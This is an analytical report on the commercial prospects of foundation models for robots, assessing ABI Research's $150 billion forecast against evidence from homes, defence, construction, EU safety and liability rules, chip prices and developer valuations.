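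Early tests suggest that NEO could do very few chores on its own. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot, it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Computerra reports that a 1X operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for all of these tasks. The hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* saw the robot lose its balance and fail to pick something up from the floor. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that operators would do much of the work at first and that early customers must accept an employee seeing their home through the robot's cameras.

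Remote work on this scale would be hard to pay for. If an operator costs $30 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would cover less than 17 hours, or about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. Those hours are also weak evidence for ABI's forecast, because a person is doing the work that the model is supposed to do. They support it only if the recordings reduce the need for operators later.

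Other makers are no closer to a mass market. Tesla has delayed the first customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 because of problems with the hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is the best evidence that a model can do housework on its own, but it comes from a trial of three chores, not from use by paying customers.

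### Defence

On 1 December 2026 the US Air Force awarded $1,999,698 to Asylon Robotics, a Pennsylvania company, to add Agility's humanoid Digit to a team of inspection robots at the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex in Georgia. A visual inspection of a C-130 transport plane or an F-15 fighter there can take days. Asylon's drones already examine the upper surfaces and its four-legged robots work from the floor, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026).

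The project aims, within 18 months, to let one person supervise at least five robots and to cut inspection time by up to 50%. The Air Force needs faster maintenance, since 73% of its major maintenance ran late in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 31% in 2019, according to a government audit reported by 商傳媒. But Digit has no results there yet. In *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*, South (2026) wrote on 4 December that the inspectors would get their humanoids soon.

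Even a successful trial might not support ABI's forecast. Nexithon Technologies argues that the Air Force is mainly buying software that assigns jobs to robots. For the inspection, cameras photograph the aircraft and an algorithm checks the images for scratches and damaged rivets, which is ordinary machine vision. According to NVIDIA, Agility trained the controller for Digit's whole body by reinforcement learning, running millions of simulated attempts in parallel. That controller keeps the robot upright and moving, which is a much narrower task than following arbitrary instructions. ABI lists Agility among the developers of vision-language-action models, so Digit may run one as well, but it doesn't need one to walk around a plane with a camera.

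The same doubt applies to defence as a whole. ABI names the contractors Palladyne AI, Helsing, Anduril and Palantir as evidence of an early market, and military spending on drones is large. But a drone can fly to a set of coordinates or follow a target in a camera image using much more specialised software. Defence would make the unexplained $56 billion more credible only if ABI counted just the machines that need a foundation model, or if armed forces came to want such models in most of their drones.

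### Heavy machinery and farming

ABI expects construction and mining to adopt foundation models later than hospitals and restaurants, but a wheel loader from the company Actor is already at work in Utah. With no operator inside, it scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck. Actor developed the system with Physical Intelligence, which describes the job as a real commercial deployment. The job suits a foundation model because a heap of gravel changes shape with every scoop, and a bucket doesn't need the precision of a hand.

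This is still a single example. Physical Intelligence's video runs at double speed, and the company has not published how much the loader moves in an hour or how often a person takes over remotely. Driverless trucks have carried ore at some mines since the late 2000s, but they follow mapped routes without a foundation model, so sales of them don't count toward ABI's market.

Network connections could be a particular problem outdoors. Most of the applications in Physical Intelligence's October announcement ran the model on distant computers, and a remote quarry may not have a connection fast enough for that. FieldAI, which works on construction and industrial sites, runs its whole system on board the robot. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, FieldAI's software estimates its own uncertainty and slows down, changes route or gathers more information when that uncertainty is high. This suits inspection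 and patrol, where a robot can usually wait.

Farming has the least evidence of adoption. Physical Intelligence mentions a company called AgRobotics and an unnamed dairy partner but doesn't describe what their robots do. Milking robots have been common on dairy farms for decades, but they rely on sensors and fixed routines. Some recent news about farm companies and humanoids concerns factory work. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the tractor maker AGCO plans to use Digit in a Kansas farm equipment plant from 2027.

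### How the evidence compares with ABI's ranking

The table ranks sectors by how much paid work robots with foundation models appear to do in them now. The order is a judgement, especially in the lower half, where the evidence is weak for every sector.

| Sector | Best present evidence | Foundation model? | ABI's figure for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restaurants and food | Nearly 40 R-noids, some of them in other industries | Yes | Part of $27 billion |
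| 2. Commercial laundry | Weave's work for Bay Area businesses, number of robots unknown | Yes | Not listed separately |
| 3. Construction and mining | One wheel loader in commercial use | Yes | Not public |
| 4. Homes | 10,000 bookings for NEO, tests by employees | Yes, with much remote help | Not public |
| 5. Defence | A $2 million inspection project that is just starting | Unclear | Not public |
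| 6. Shops and hotels | More humanoids in public places, many for entertainment | Mostly unknown | Part of $27 billion |
| 7. Hospitals | Older pilots of Eve, delivery carts | Eve in part, carts no | $16 billion |
| 8. Farming | Two partners of Physical Intelligence, no details | Probably | Not public |

ABI's largest published figure outside factories and warehouses is $27 billion for restaurants, shops and hotels, which only partly matches the top of this ranking. Food preparation has real customers, and laundry would strengthen the case if ABI counts it under hospitality. Shops and hotels themselves contribute little so far.

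The two rankings differ most on hospitals, which ABI expects to be a $16 billion market and to start earlier than construction. Current evidence suggests that construction is starting first, since a loader with a foundation model is already doing commercial work while hospitals mainly use simpler carts. Hospitals could still become the larger market because they have a lot of repetitive support work, but ABI's healthcare figure has the least supporting evidence of the four amounts it published.

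## Safety rules and liability

A robot can hurt someone while doing its job perfectly, so buyers need evidence that it is safe as well as evidence that it works. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs the safety evidence before it can sell the robot. Foundation models make this evidence harder to produce, because the usual method of showing safety assumes that engineers know how the robot will move.

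### How engineers show that a robot is safe

The method starts with a risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a robot could injure someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and severe each injury would be. They remove a hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and warn users about any remaining risk. A fixed program keeps the list short. If an arm always swings from the conveyor to the pallet, engineers can see where it might crush a hand and put a fence there.

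Where people work beside the robot without a fence, engineers rely on measured limits. One option is to stop the arm when a person comes too close. The distance this takes is roughly

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + d_s

- v_h is the speed of the person walking towards the robot, and v_r is the speed of the robot.
- t_r is the time the system needs to react, and t_s is the time the arm needs to stop.
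- d_s is the distance the arm travels while it brakes.

Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. Then S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus a margin for sensor error.

The other option is to allow contact but limit its force. An international specification from 2016 set the limit for a steady squeeze at 140 newtons for the hand (about the weight of 14 kilograms) and 65 newtons for the face.

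The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper and the objects it handles. The new edition has more detailed requirements for safety controls and adds some for cybersecurity. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the danger depends on how the robot is used, such as whether its arm is holding a sponge or a knife.

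### Limiting a model that nobody can trace

Kube and colleagues describe classical robot control as deterministic but inflexible. Safety engineers have relied on that determinism. A learned model gives them no fixed path to check, and the robot may pick up objects that nobody listed in advance. Engineers therefore have to assume that the arm could move anywhere within its reach, at full speed, with anything in its gripper.

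The foundation model proposes a movement, and a separate safety controller, a much simpler computer, checks the robot arm's position, speed and distance from the nearest person against fixed limits. If the arm violates a limit, the controller stops the motors. The controller's program is short enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

But the controller has no information about the task, so it can't distinguish a knife from a spoon or detect that the robot is handing a patient the wrong medicine. It also slows the robot when people are nearby. In the earlier warehouse example, each robot hour cost $16 including the helper, and the robot worked at 60% of human speed. If it has to run at half its normal speed for a quarter of the time, its average falls to 52.5% of human speed. The cost of an hour's worth of human work then rises from $26.67 to $30.48, which is more than a typical US warehouse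 worker costs.

Stopping the motors isn't always safe either, since a two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over. In 2025 ISO, the international standards body, started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Such projects often take about three years, which would put publication in 2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to build its own safety case or keep people away from the humanoid, and keeping people away gives up much of the advantage of a robot built for human workplaces. Humanoids on a stable wheeled base largely avoid the risk of falling.

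### When the EU requires an outside assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but for a short list of products they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do assessments. The list includes machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but only those "ensuring safety functions".

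EU law requires outside assessment of machinery with self-evolving behaviour only if the learning system itself protects people. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) gives the example of an emergency stop that uses machine learning. The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue* overstates the requirement by reporting that all machinery with self-evolving behaviour needs assessment by a notified body. It also says Skild's S1 model closely fits the definition of such machinery.

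| Design of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A learned model moves the arm, and a conventional controller stops it near people | The manufacturer |
| A learned model decides when to stop for people, and keeps learning at work | A notified body, for the safety system only |
| A learned model decides when to stop for people, but no longer learns | Disputed |

A separate safety controller therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. However, makers of conventional controllers and sensors that detect people can do without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission has officially cited. According to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026), the Commission was still preparing its first citations under the new law in April 2026.

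### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and testing organisations disagree about whether the term covers models that stop learning before deployment, as most robot models do. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) concludes that the regulation's AI provisions do not apply to fully trained systems. Intertek (2025) concludes that they do, because the systems' behaviour was learned and remains hard to predict. Both organisations had an interest in their answer, since TÜV AI.Lab was arguing that machinery law left gaps that only the EU's AI Act could fill, and Intertek sells assessments.

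The preamble supports both readings in part. Recital 55 in the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model arguably meets the first condition but hardly the second, since nobody programmed its movements. Recital 54 gives the systems' opacity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and freezing a model changes neither. However, "self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that changes by itself, which a frozen model does not do. The narrow reading therefore fits the wording better, but since the wide one is closer to the regulation's purpose, a cautious manufacturer would send any learned safety function to a notified body.

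Models that learn a new task from a video make the question even harder, because the robot's behaviour may change while the model's parameters stay fixed.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation* reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but not the draft on AI safety functions, because the editors had not yet agreed on it.

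Whether a model counts as self-evolving also matters for robots that need no notified body. If it does and works with some autonomy, the robot must not act outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where software performs safety functions, the machine must also be able to record data on safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. Where relevant, the robot must communicate what it is going to do and why. This is easier for systems that generate a text description of the next step than for a model that outputs only joint positions.

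It is hard to define the task of a robot that is sold as able to do any task. Mahler points out that users often choose and change a robot's tasks and working area, and leaves the problem to future standards. Customers who retrain a robot also take on some legal risk. For example, a laundry might teach its towel-folding robot to use a hot iron, which the manufacturer never planned for. If the robot then needs a new guard and changes to its safety controls, the laundry has the legal duties of a manufacturer for that robot. Ordinary fine-tuning on another kind of towel would not have this effect.

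The European Union exempts machines specially designed for military use from these rules, so the rules don't slow the defence part of the market ABI forecasts. It also exempts many household appliances, which other product laws cover. The rules may not apply to a home humanoid if it counts as a household appliance.

### The AI Act and the new liability rules

Until July 2026, robot makers expected to face both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has largely separated the two. It took effect on 27 July and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission must now add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives 2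 August 2028 as the date by which these requirements should apply. Robot makers will therefore work under the new machinery rules without these requirements for about a year and a half after January 2027.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that serves only automation, convenience or performance does not perform a safety function, which seems to exclude a model that only folds towels. But the law firm Steptoe notes that AI still counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A model that controls a heavy arm might meet that test, unless a separate controller prevents the harm. Even then, the high-risk rules apply only where machinery law requires third-party assessment.

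Approval before sale doesn't settle who pays after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The blog KI-Codex points out that, unlike a regulation, the directive needs national laws to put it into effect. People injured by a defective product could already claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes clear that software is a product too, so someone injured by a robot could claim against the model's developer as well as the robot's maker. Developers also remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce.

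Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the injured person would struggle to prove one. Both powers matter for models whose decisions engineers cannot trace, and they give developers a strong reason to keep records of training data, updates and robot behaviour. The directive also lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. Izquierdo Grau (2026) argues that this ground should not extend to AI that stays the same after deployment, but such AI can still be defective on ordinary grounds. The directive does not cover damage to property that a business uses only for work, so who pays for a broken pallet of goods will depend on contracts.

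The United States has no comparable approval step for workplace robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces safe, but the national robot standard is voluntary. Its 2025 edition adopts ISO 10218. Injured workers usually receive compensation through their employer's insurance and can't sue the employer, so any lawsuit is likely to be against the robot's manufacturer. China bases many of its industrial robot standards on ISO's. In 2025, its industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoids, as part of a wider effort to build up the industry.

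### The comparison with driver assistance

ABI Research expects many robots to use foundation models the way cars use driver-assistance systems, which brake or steer while a person remains in charge. It argues that robots could "leap-frog" cars in scale of deployment because they can pay for themselves in so many controlled environments.

The argument has a sound basis, because cars travel at high speed among strangers and can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway, whereas warehouse operators can train everyone who works near a robot, mark off its area and, in most cases, stop an arm without harm.

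Whether robots could overtake cars depends on which cars ABI means. Manufacturers sell roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Even if only half had driver assistance, that would be 30 times the 1.5 million robots that ABI counted for 2025. There are only thousands of driverless taxis, so robots already far outnumber them, although few of those robots run foundation models.

Driver assistance also spread under conditions that robots don't share. The driver is already in the car, supervises the system for free and takes much of the blame when it fails, whereas a robot's operator has to pay someone to supervise it. A robot that needed one person's full attention would save no labour, so a commercial robot has to work more like a driverless car.

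Driverless cars took much longer than their developers promised. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. If robots needed the same 11 years from the first vision-language-action model in 2023, they would reach a comparable point in 2034, two years before ABI's forecast ends. Robots in controlled workplaces could well get there sooner, but after 11 years Waymo had only begun a limited service.

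Blame for crashes involving driving automation has shifted from drivers towards manufacturers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. In 2025 a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million in damages, though the driver wasn't paying attention while using its Autopilot system. A person supervising five robots can't watch every movement, so robot makers will find it harder than carmakers did to blame the supervisor.

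Recalls show the risk of running one model on a whole fleet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. If a similar fault idled 1,000 rented robots for a month, the supplier would lose $3.3 million in income at the minimum monthly fee given earlier, about $3,333 per robot, before it paid for repairs or damages.

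ABI's argument that robots will overtake cars also applies only to factories and warehouses, which account for about a third of the $150 billion. In hospitals, restaurants and shops, robots will meet people who haven't been trained to work around them, as cars do on the road.

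## Who would be paid

Several companies share the money a warehouse pays to rent a robot, though the warehouse may get a single monthly bill. The robot maker builds the machine and an integrator installs it. A model developer supplies the foundation model, a cloud provider rents out the computers that train it, and a chip maker sells the computer inside the robot. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

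### How one payment divides

The earlier warehouse example gives a rough idea of the shares. That robot cost $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years, excluding the helper's wages. In the table, annual upkeep is 12.5% of the robot's price, and the figure for the on-board computer is the current price of NVIDIA's most powerful robot module. The other amounts are assumptions.

| Recipient | Product or service | Five-year total | Share |
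|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The machine without its main computer | $65,000 | 32.5% |
| Service firm | Upkeep | $62,500 | 31% |
| Integrator | Design and installation | $30,000 | 15% |
| Model developer | Software, after cloud costs | $30,000 | 15% |
| Cloud provider | Training and remote computing | $7,500 | 4% |
| Chip maker | On-board computer | $5,000 | 2.5% |

If the $150 billion covered everything customers spend on such robots, and they spent it in these proportions, model developers would receive $22.5 billion and chip makers $3.75 billion. ABI's separate forecast for robot chips, $4.9 billion in 2035, is in the same range. This slightly favours the widest reading of the $150 billion, in which it includes the robots themselves, but the evidence is weak because ABI's chip forecast also covers robots that don't run foundation models.

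### Computers on the robot, on site and in the cloud

ABI Research expects these robots to need computing power from a chip on the robot, a local server and a cloud platform. It credits NVIDIA with setting the trend.

The chip on the robot handles whatever can't wait, such as keeping an arm steady or stopping for a person. The chip maker makes one sale per robot. A local server in the factory or warehouse can run models too large for a battery-powered machine, and several robots can share it. π0 typically needs up to a tenth of a second of computing every half second, so one processor could serve at most five robots, and fewer if their requests overlap. Five of NVIDIA's top modules cost about $25,000. A cheaper server could save money if the robots can use simpler boards and the site has a dependable wireless network.

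Cloud providers rent out computers for training, simulation and retraining. ABI Research names Amazon's AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as well placed to do this. Their main customers are model developers, who need most of this computing before they have anything to sell, so a cloud provider can profit even if the model never sells. Physical Intelligence's new service also runs finished models over the internet, which shifts spending from one-time purchases from chip makers to ongoing payments to cloud providers.

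NVIDIA earns money in all three places, since cloud providers rent out its processors too. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about $10 billion a year for NVIDIA's sales to makers of robots, cars and drones, out of total sales of roughly $303 billion. ABI expects all suppliers' sales of chips for robots to total only $1.47 billion in 2026, so most of the $10 billion probably comes from cars and from the large processors that train models.

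### The price of a robot's computer

In July 2026 NVIDIA raised the prices of Jetson, its line of small computers for robots, by up to 101%. It gave no reason, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, but industry observers suspected that the rising cost of memory chips was the cause. The module prices below apply to orders of at least 1,000.

| Jetson product | Memory | Old price | New price |
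|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 module | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 |
| T4000 module | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 |
| AGX Orin module (older generation) | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 |
| Orin Nano module | 8 GB | $299 | $399 |
| AGX Thor developer kit | 128 GB | $3,499 | $5,499 |
| Orin Nano Super developer kit | 8 GB | $249 | $399 |

In the warehouse example, the extra $2,000 for a T5000 would add about 17 cents to the cost of an hour's worth of human work. Few buyers of a $100,000 robot would notice. On a $20,000 home robot, the same $2,000 would be 10% of the price.

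NVIDIA plans cheaper boards. ServeTheHome expects the T3000 and T2000, with 32 and 16 gigabytes of memory, in the first quarter of 2027. The entry-level Orin Nano 2 should follow by mid-2027, with roughly twice the performance of the Orin Nano Super, according to JetsonHacks (2026).

ABI lists four rivals to Jetson: Intel's Core Ultra, AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded, Qualcomm's Dragonwing and Ambarella's CV7. IDC's *Physical AI and Robotics Take Center Stage at Computex Taipei 2026* (2026) reports that Intel has set up a robotics unit with more than 130 commercial design partnerships, and that Qualcomm aimed to have a new Dragonwing chip ready for production robots by September 2026. Intel ran Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on its own chip and got up to 1.3 times as much work per watt as on Jetson Thor. That would help a robot's battery last longer, but Intel chose the test, and work per watt doesn't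 measure how much work a buyer gets for each dollar.

CUDA, the software many robot programs use to run on NVIDIA's processors, also protects the company from rivals. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion among robot developers, one wrote that people who need CUDA and can't rewrite their programs have no real alternative. Rivals will probably find it easier to win new designs than to replace Jetson in existing robots.

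### What model developers earn now

Skild AI has published the clearest sales figure. In September 2026 it passed $100 million in run-rate revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year). TNW reported that it reached that level ten months after its first commercial deployment and had more than 60 paying customers, up from eight earlier in the year.

Skild AI attributes 10% of this revenue to "mobility" and 4% to "Fetch solutions". Fetch is probably the line of warehouse robots that came with Zebra Technologies' robotics automation business, which Skild bought in April. If so, the purchase added about $4 million a year and explains little of the growth. Skild has not said how much of the other $86 million comes from licences, engineering work or equipment. Sacra, an investor-research site, describes Skild's business as built on model licences, specialised software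 and cloud services, but gives no amounts.

Licences alone seem unlikely to explain Skild's revenue. Its software runs on hundreds of robots. If there are 500, the company earns $200,000 a year from each, at least 20 times the $5,000 to $10,000 left for software in the warehouse example. Customers are probably also paying for a lot of engineering, or for development projects that don't yet involve many robots.

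The dates support the same conclusion. Tutova reports that Skild earned roughly $30 million in under six months of 2025, but its first commercial deployment was around November. Unless nearly all the money arrived in the last weeks of December, some of it came from work before that deployment. Earning $30 million in under six months is also an annual run rate above $60 million, so Skild's business had grown by about two-thirds by September. Comparing $30 million directly with $100 million would wrongly suggest that it had more than tripled.

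Customers who pay for engineering clearly want the result, but engineering revenue grows only as fast as a company can hire engineers. A developer can license a finished model for another thousand robots at little extra cost, so a buyer of Skild's shares would want to know which kind of revenue is growing.

Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October 2026, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (report summarised in Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). It had opened its models to outside developers only that month. FieldAI, which sells to construction firms, data centre operators and defence companies, reports more than $135 million from over 30 customers. That total isn't comparable with Skild's figure because it combines revenue with signed contracts, which may cover work FieldAI has yet to do.

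### Valuations far ahead of sales

In early 2026, ABI Research warned of "a misalignment between valuations and value", citing valuations of $39 billion for Figure and about $2 billion each for Agility Robotics and Unitree. Investors have since raised several of the valuations behind that warning.

| Company | ABI's figure | Later figure | Latest known sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $4.5 billion | $14 billion, January | $100 million run rate |
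| Physical Intelligence | $5.6 billion | About $20 billion under discussion, October | None |
| Agility Robotics | $2.1 billion | $2.5 billion, June | $1.8 million in 2025 |
| FieldAI | Not given | $10 billion under a signed term sheet, October | Part of $135 million |

ABI's figure for Skild was probably out of date on publication, because Bloomberg reported a new valuation on 14 January in *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026). Physical Intelligence raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion earlier in the year, before the October talks about a round of at least $1 billion. FieldAI's $700 million round had not closed when Stanciuc (2026) described it on 2 October in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*. ABI's $1.7 billion figure for Unitree predates the company's share sale in Shanghai.

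Smaller developers have also raised large sums. Generalist AI raised $400 million in June at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Genesis AI raised $500 million in November at a $3.5 billion valuation.

The newer figures strengthen ABI's warning about model developers. Skild's valuation is 140 times its run-rate revenue, and Physical Intelligence's would have doubled since ABI's note even without the October talks. But they weaken the contrast with Agility, which ABI presented as a company with real customers and a modest price. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the merger that took Agility public valued it at $2.5 billion. *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports 2025 sales of only $1.8 million and an operating loss of close to $140 million.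 Agility was therefore valued at nearly 1,400 times its 2025 sales, about ten times Skild's ratio. It also has more than $300 million in conditional orders for its next robot.

Investors would answer that current sales are the wrong measure for such a young industry. One model can run many kinds of robot, so a successful developer could sell to the whole industry without building a factory. *China's humanoid robot makers pivot from 'body' to 'brain'* (The Star, 2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who named foundation models and real-world data as the main bottlenecks for humanoids. A company that removes a bottleneck can usually charge a high price for doing so.

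Stanciuc puts the combined value of Skild, Physical Intelligence and FieldAI at roughly $35 billion. For investors to earn 20% a year for ten years, the three companies would have to be worth about 6.2 times as much in 2036, or $217 billion. At ten times yearly sales, a generous price for a maturing software company, they would need combined yearly sales of nearly $22 billion.

If ABI's $150 billion covers only models, and customers spend that much, the three developers would need about 14% of the market, which is plausible. If it covers whole robots, and the money is divided as in the warehouse example, they would need almost all of the $22.5 billion that would go to model developers. The investors' case therefore depends on what the forecast covers, which is still unclear. An investor could still do very well by picking the one company that succeeds.

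Some backers also have reasons to invest other than profits from models. NVIDIA owns part of Skild. Skild's S1 model runs on NVIDIA's computing systems, and Skild's robots assemble NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA would gain from a larger robot industry even if its Skild shares did badly. Samsung, LG and Schneider Electric also invested in Skild and could use its software in their own factories. Investment from these companies is weaker evidence of future model profits than investment from a company with no other interest.

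### What could push model prices down

Of the threats that ABI lists, open-source software and Chinese competition bear most directly on what a developer can charge for a model.

Several capable models already have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters for free and adapt them. These include Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, and Xiaomi's Xiaomi-Robotics-0. A paid model has to be worth its price compared with the cost of adapting a free one.

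That cost per robot falls as a company uses more robots. Suppose a company needs two engineers, at $200,000 a year each, to adapt and maintain a free model. With 20 robots, it would spend $20,000 per robot and would save money by paying a developer $7,500 per robot instead. With 1,000 robots, it would spend $400 per robot, or $4,000 if it needed ten times as many engineers. The largest customers, which ABI expects to adopt the models first, could most easily refuse a high price.

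Free models are also getting cheaper to run. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse Computing cut the size of π0.5 by 60% so that it fits on the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano Super, where the original ran out of memory. That kit costs $399, compared with $4,999 for a T5000. On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, one of the compressed versions scored 30.8% and the original 20.5%. Both scores are far too low for unattended work, but the compression evidently didn't damage the model. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* explains how to use a different compression method on NVIDIA's more powerful board. NVIDIA has good reason to encourage free models, since they give people something to run on its hardware.

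General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 4 could also take over part of the work. Many systems already separate planning from movement, so a customer could rent a general model to decide the next step and pay a robotics company only for the part that moves the robot's arm. The general model's developer can spread its costs over office work, coding and other uses. The best general model in the RobotWorld simulation completed only 19% of tasks in early October 2026, which leaves specialised developers an advantage in movement. General models are improving quickly, so it is hard to judge how long that advantage will last.

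The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have also entered the field, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Both are known for open-weight language models, and DeepSeek in particular for low prices. If they release robot models on similar terms, competitors will find it hard to charge much for a general model without added service.

DeepSeek has already secured a possible customer in Unitree. It bought shares in Unitree's stock market listing, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that Unitree agreed to give DeepSeek preference when buying model training and technical services. DeepSeek will favour Unitree's robots in return. Such agreements could keep American developers out of much of the Chinese market, which dominated humanoid shipments in 2025. NVIDIA faces less risk for now because China's humanoid industry still depends on its chips and software,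 according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*.

### What could hold prices up

A developer with many robots at work collects data that isn't available to download. Skild concedes that a robot that can already reliably open one kind of bottle learns little from opening thousands more. But it argues that a general model can still learn from that robot's experience when it is combined with experience from many other jobs, and that each new customer should then need less extra training. The drop in interventions at Weave Robotics supports at least the first of these claims.

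But the advantage may not last. A rich newcomer can buy varied data without having customers, as Xiaomi did with its handheld grippers. Large customers may also realise what their data is worth and ask for a discount or keep the data to themselves.

Safety rules could protect model prices for longer. A free model comes with no company to help prepare the safety evidence or share the blame after an accident. Customers are also slow to switch models because engineers may have to repeat much of the testing already done on a robot. But the model's developer may not get the extra money. If a separate controller keeps people safe, its maker can charge for certification, and NVIDIA has introduced a certified controller, IGX Thor.

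Service is the most familiar way to charge for free software. A warehouse operator loses money whenever its robots stop, so it will pay for overnight support. ABI expects the eventual winners to be the companies that build support networks in new markets, through cloud services, dependable models or hardware that is easy to repair. Service helps a company protect its sales but does less for its profits, because each additional customer needs more technicians. A model developer that mainly sells service would therefore deserve a much lower valuation than one that mainly sells licences.

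### Robot makers with their own models

Figure, Tesla and 1X develop the models for their own humanoids. A customer who buys NEO pays 1X for the robot and its Redwood model together, and no outside developer gets any of the money. If such companies dominate, foundation models could be widely used while the separate market for them stays small. To count these models, ABI would then have to assign them part of each robot's price.

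Genesis AI makes robotic hands, a glove for recording human movements, a simulator, a foundation model and a robot called Eno, according to Voss (2026), in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*. It can therefore design the hand and the model to suit each other, but it has to pay to develop all of these products. It also collects data mainly from its own machines, whereas Skild can collect data from many manufacturers' robots.

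Other robot makers charge for software separately. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Agility bills buyers of its Digit robot for software and maintenance, and its rental contract with GXO combines the robot with Arc, a program that manages the fleet. The delivery-robot company Serve Robotics has begun selling its connectivity and data tools to other robot companies, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026).

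Palladyne AI aims to license its software for drone swarms at 5% to 10% of the whole system's cost. On a $100,000 warehouse robot, that would be a total of $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $37,500 for software and cloud computing over five years in the example. Drone software is a different product, and developers could charge more for a foundation model that replaces more labour. But if 5% to 10% became the usual rate and the $150 billion covered complete robot systems, all software companies together would receive $7.5 billion to $15 billion, less than the three best-funded developers would need to justify their valuations.

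## Whether the figure adds up

Even without ABI's own robot numbers and prices, it's possible to work backwards from the $150 billion. If customers pay every year for the models their robots use, the size of the market is

M = N × s × y

- N is the number of robots in use.
- s is the share of them that run a foundation model.
- y is what a customer pays per robot per year.

N × s is the number of robots whose owners pay for a model. If only licence fees count towards the total, a $150 billion market would require 12.5 million of these robots at $12,000 a year each, or 50 million at $3,000. The table adds three other prices, based on Palladyne AI's licence figures and the earlier warehouse example.

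| Yearly payment per robot | What the money might buy | Robots needed for $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | A licence at 7.5% of the price of a $100,000 robot, spread over five years | 100 million |
| $3,000 | A cheap yearly licence | 50 million |
| $7,500 | Software and cloud computing in the warehouse example | 20 million |
| $12,000 | An expensive yearly licence | 12.5 million |
| $40,000 | A whole rented robot, with software and upkeep | 3.75 million |

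### How many robots there could be

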